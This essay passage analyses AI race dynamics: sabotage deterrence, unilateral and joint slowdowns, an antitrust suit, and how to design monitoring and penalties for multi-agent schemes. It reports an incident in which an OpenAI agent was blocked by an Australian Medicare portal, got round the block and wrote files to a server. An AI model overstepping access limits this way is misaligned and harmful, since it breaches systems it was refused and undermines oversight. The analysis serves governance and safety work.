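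Structural defection is the harder objection to answer. Katzke and Futerman reply that no state gains by cheating, but this depends on the payoffs they assume. A government that felt sure it could control the technology might value winning alone at 12 instead of 2. It would then gain by racing against a rival that held back, so trusting the rival would not remove its reason to race. Companies are more likely than states to be in that position, because a company that pulls ahead keeps the profits while the rest of the world bears most of the harm if something goes wrong.

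### Threats of sabotage

Threats might restrain states where trust isn't enough. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. States can already sabotage each other's AI projects, above all through cyberattacks. If each expects the others to disable any project that threatens them, none gains by starting one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that the major powers may soon be in this situation and could keep it stable with care. They deny that they are calling for attacks.

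The threat works by changing the payoffs. If rivals would wreck the project of the government that values winning alone at 12 half the time, leaving it with nothing, then racing against a state that holds back is worth 6 on average, less than the 10 from mutual restraint. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which the government should hold back if it is more than 20 per cent sure that its rival will.

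*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising but unlikely to stop progress for good, and warns that sabotage could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack, the only threat left would be to bomb them, which would make the situation dangerously unstable. Successfully protecting a project from theft would therefore also make the peace less stable.

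Accidents are a particular problem for a scheme that depends on states breaking into each other's computers. AI agents now sometimes do that without orders. A state that finds an intruder in its systems may have to decide quickly whether a rival has begun an attack.

### A breach that nobody ordered

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. The agent was looking for figures on public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal blocked its access to some of the information, and the agent found a way round the block. It saw internal file names and unpublished statistics. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* adds that it wrote files to an internal server. Neither OpenAI nor the government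 found that it had reached anyone's personal records, and the deputy prime minister called the effects relatively minor.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, while reviewing its records for misbehaviour. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, by emailing a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. The company told ITPro (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*) that its models "took actions we did not intend", and said it had spent the last month of the delay checking the facts. The government set up a taskforce, which is also considering whether anyone committed a crime.

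Australia and OpenAI are not rivals and had no agreement about AI. But suppose they had both joined a scheme of mutual restraint, and the Australians had found the intruder themselves. How should the Australians have interpreted the intrusion?

OpenAI did not intend the breach, but the most likely cause is the agent's design. Something in its training or instructions probably led it to value getting an answer over respecting a refusal. There is no sign of an accident in the narrow sense, such as a garbled message, because the portal refused the request and the agent went around the refusal. The test may have added pressure by rewarding answers, but OpenAI also set the test. A state in Australia's position should therefore expect the same thing to happen again until OpenAI changes the agent, however sincere its apology.

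A principal's denial that it ordered the breach is weak evidence, because a principal that had ordered it would deny it too. There is better evidence that OpenAI did not order this one. The agent took dull statistics that matched its assigned question, from an old system of no military value. OpenAI also reported the breach itself, which a company that had ordered a break-in would rarely do. Late disclosure makes that report weaker evidence. If the Australians had discovered the intrusion in July, they would have had no explanation for it.

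A state that treats every breach by a rival's AI agent as an attack will eventually retaliate over a malfunction, but excusing every breach the agent's principal didn't order gives states a reason to use loosely supervised agents and then disown them. Separating liability from retaliation avoids the worst of both problems. The principal pays for the damage and shows that it has fixed the fault, whether or not it ordered the breach, and the injured side reserves heavier measures for breaches that show signs of having been ordered. A state that cheats through its agents then still has to pay whenever a breach is detected.

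### Slowing down alone and slowing down together

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies slow the development of the most advanced models so that safety work can catch up. Under the plan, as described in the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, to check whether it follows the practices it claims. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would afterwards seek agreement with the rest of the world.

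On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him calling the delay "substantial", because American AI companies are usually only a few months apart and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If two American companies are three months apart, a six-week delay takes up nearly half of that gap.

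This delay is unilateral restraint, because Anthropic did not make it conditional on what its rivals do. Rivals benefit from the delay whether or not they slow down too, so it gives them no new reason to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player that holds back alone falls behind its rivals. In a trust dilemma, holding back alone may help by making rivals more confident that the company would keep a joint agreement.

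Restraint builds confidence only if outsiders can see it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The blog accepts that there was some delay, because the company had already mentioned one of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement would be legally risky. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety research.

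Evaluators inside the company could answer this objection. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have so far given less than the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. Arms control inspectors face a similar conflict between access and secrecy.

Investors didn't obviously punish the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that afternoon, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the essay. A longer delay, or one that let a rival release a better model first, would be a more serious test of their reaction.

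Antitrust law is an obstacle to joint restraint but not to unilateral restraint. On 18 September four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the customers argue that the companies largely coordinated on 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay and leaders of the other three publicly agreed with him. The customers say slower progress makes a paid subscription worth less. The suit continues, and *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the judge refused in November to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case.

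The customers object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", as quoted in the Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, but not to a company that slows down by itself. If the courts agree, American law will allow a company to slow down alone, which puts it at a competitive disadvantage, but forbid it from promising to slow down if its rivals do, which could reduce that disadvantage. The suit cites a statement from July in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged intense pressure not to slow down alone. The obstacle is structural, because replacing any of the chief executives would change neither the pressure nor the law.

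The customers still have a point, because an agreement among the largest sellers to offer less is how a cartel works, and a court can't tell a safety agreement from a cartel by its effect on the product. Their lawyer argues that private deals between companies that profit from AI are the wrong way to keep it safe. The customers accept that companies may ask Congress for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering some safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies need not wait for one. President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation, so neither a law nor a waiver looks close.

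### What a workable scheme needs, and what it costs

Any scheme with many members needs graduated responses, because honest members will breach it by accident. A member might owe an explanation and compensation after a first breach, lose some privileges after a second, and face exclusion only if breaches continue.

Cheats can also use an allowance meant for honest mistakes. Suppose the 100 agents that each err on one day in a thousand are each excused a fixed number of breaches a year. With one excused breach, about five honest agents a year will exceed the allowance. With two, fewer than one will, but an agent that wants to cheat can do so twice a year without being punished. If all 100 did this, the total would rise from about 37 breaches a year to 200. Compensation limits the problem, since an agent that repays what it gained doesn't profit from an excused breach. The remaining choice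 is between punishing some honest agents and tolerating some cheats, and Green and Porter's cartel shows that keeping cheating unprofitable may require punishing agents for bad luck.

To establish the cause of a breach, a scheme also needs records that agents can't alter, a deadline for reporting breaches, and investigators who can rerun the agent with one thing changed. Both sides should agree on these before a breach, because afterwards the side at fault has reasons to refuse. Some companies and states will stay out of a scheme because investigators will learn secrets. Investigations also take time, during which the injured side has to hold back without knowing whether another breach is coming. The methods are immature too, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* lists tracing a failure to particular agents in a group as an open problem. Where a limit is simple enough, writing it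 as a short program that both sides can read, as in a program equilibrium, would leave less to investigate.

Checkers should differ from each other and from the agents they check, even if that means using worse ones. Suppose a developer has three identical checkers, which all miss the same 10 per cent of breaches, and replaces two of them with weaker models that each miss 30 per cent but fail independently. The share of breaches that escape all three falls from 10 per cent to 0.9 per cent. Checkers from different developers cost more to run, raise more false alarms between them, and need access to work that developers would rather hide from competitors. They may also miss the same breaches if they learned from much the same data. A buyer therefore has to plant some breaches and measure how often the checkers miss the same ones.

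None of this helps for long if agents gain by defecting. To deter them, someone must have the power to impose a penalty, and the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the gain. If a scheduler gains 2 points by overbooking and a monitor catches one breach in four, the penalty must be more than 8 points. An honest scheduler that errs will sometimes incur the same penalty, though at these error rates it loses less than a point a year on average.

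Within one country, a government can give firms the incentive to restrain themselves. For AI developers, it could pass a law that binds all of them or grant an antitrust waiver that lets them make binding agreements with each other. A law can be slow and badly aimed, though, and too broad a waiver would let companies divide up the market in the name of safety. States have no such authority above them, so they have to create the incentives themselves, through trade, inspection or the threat of sabotage. The threat of sabotage is the quickest to arrange but also the most likely to turn a malfunction into a war.
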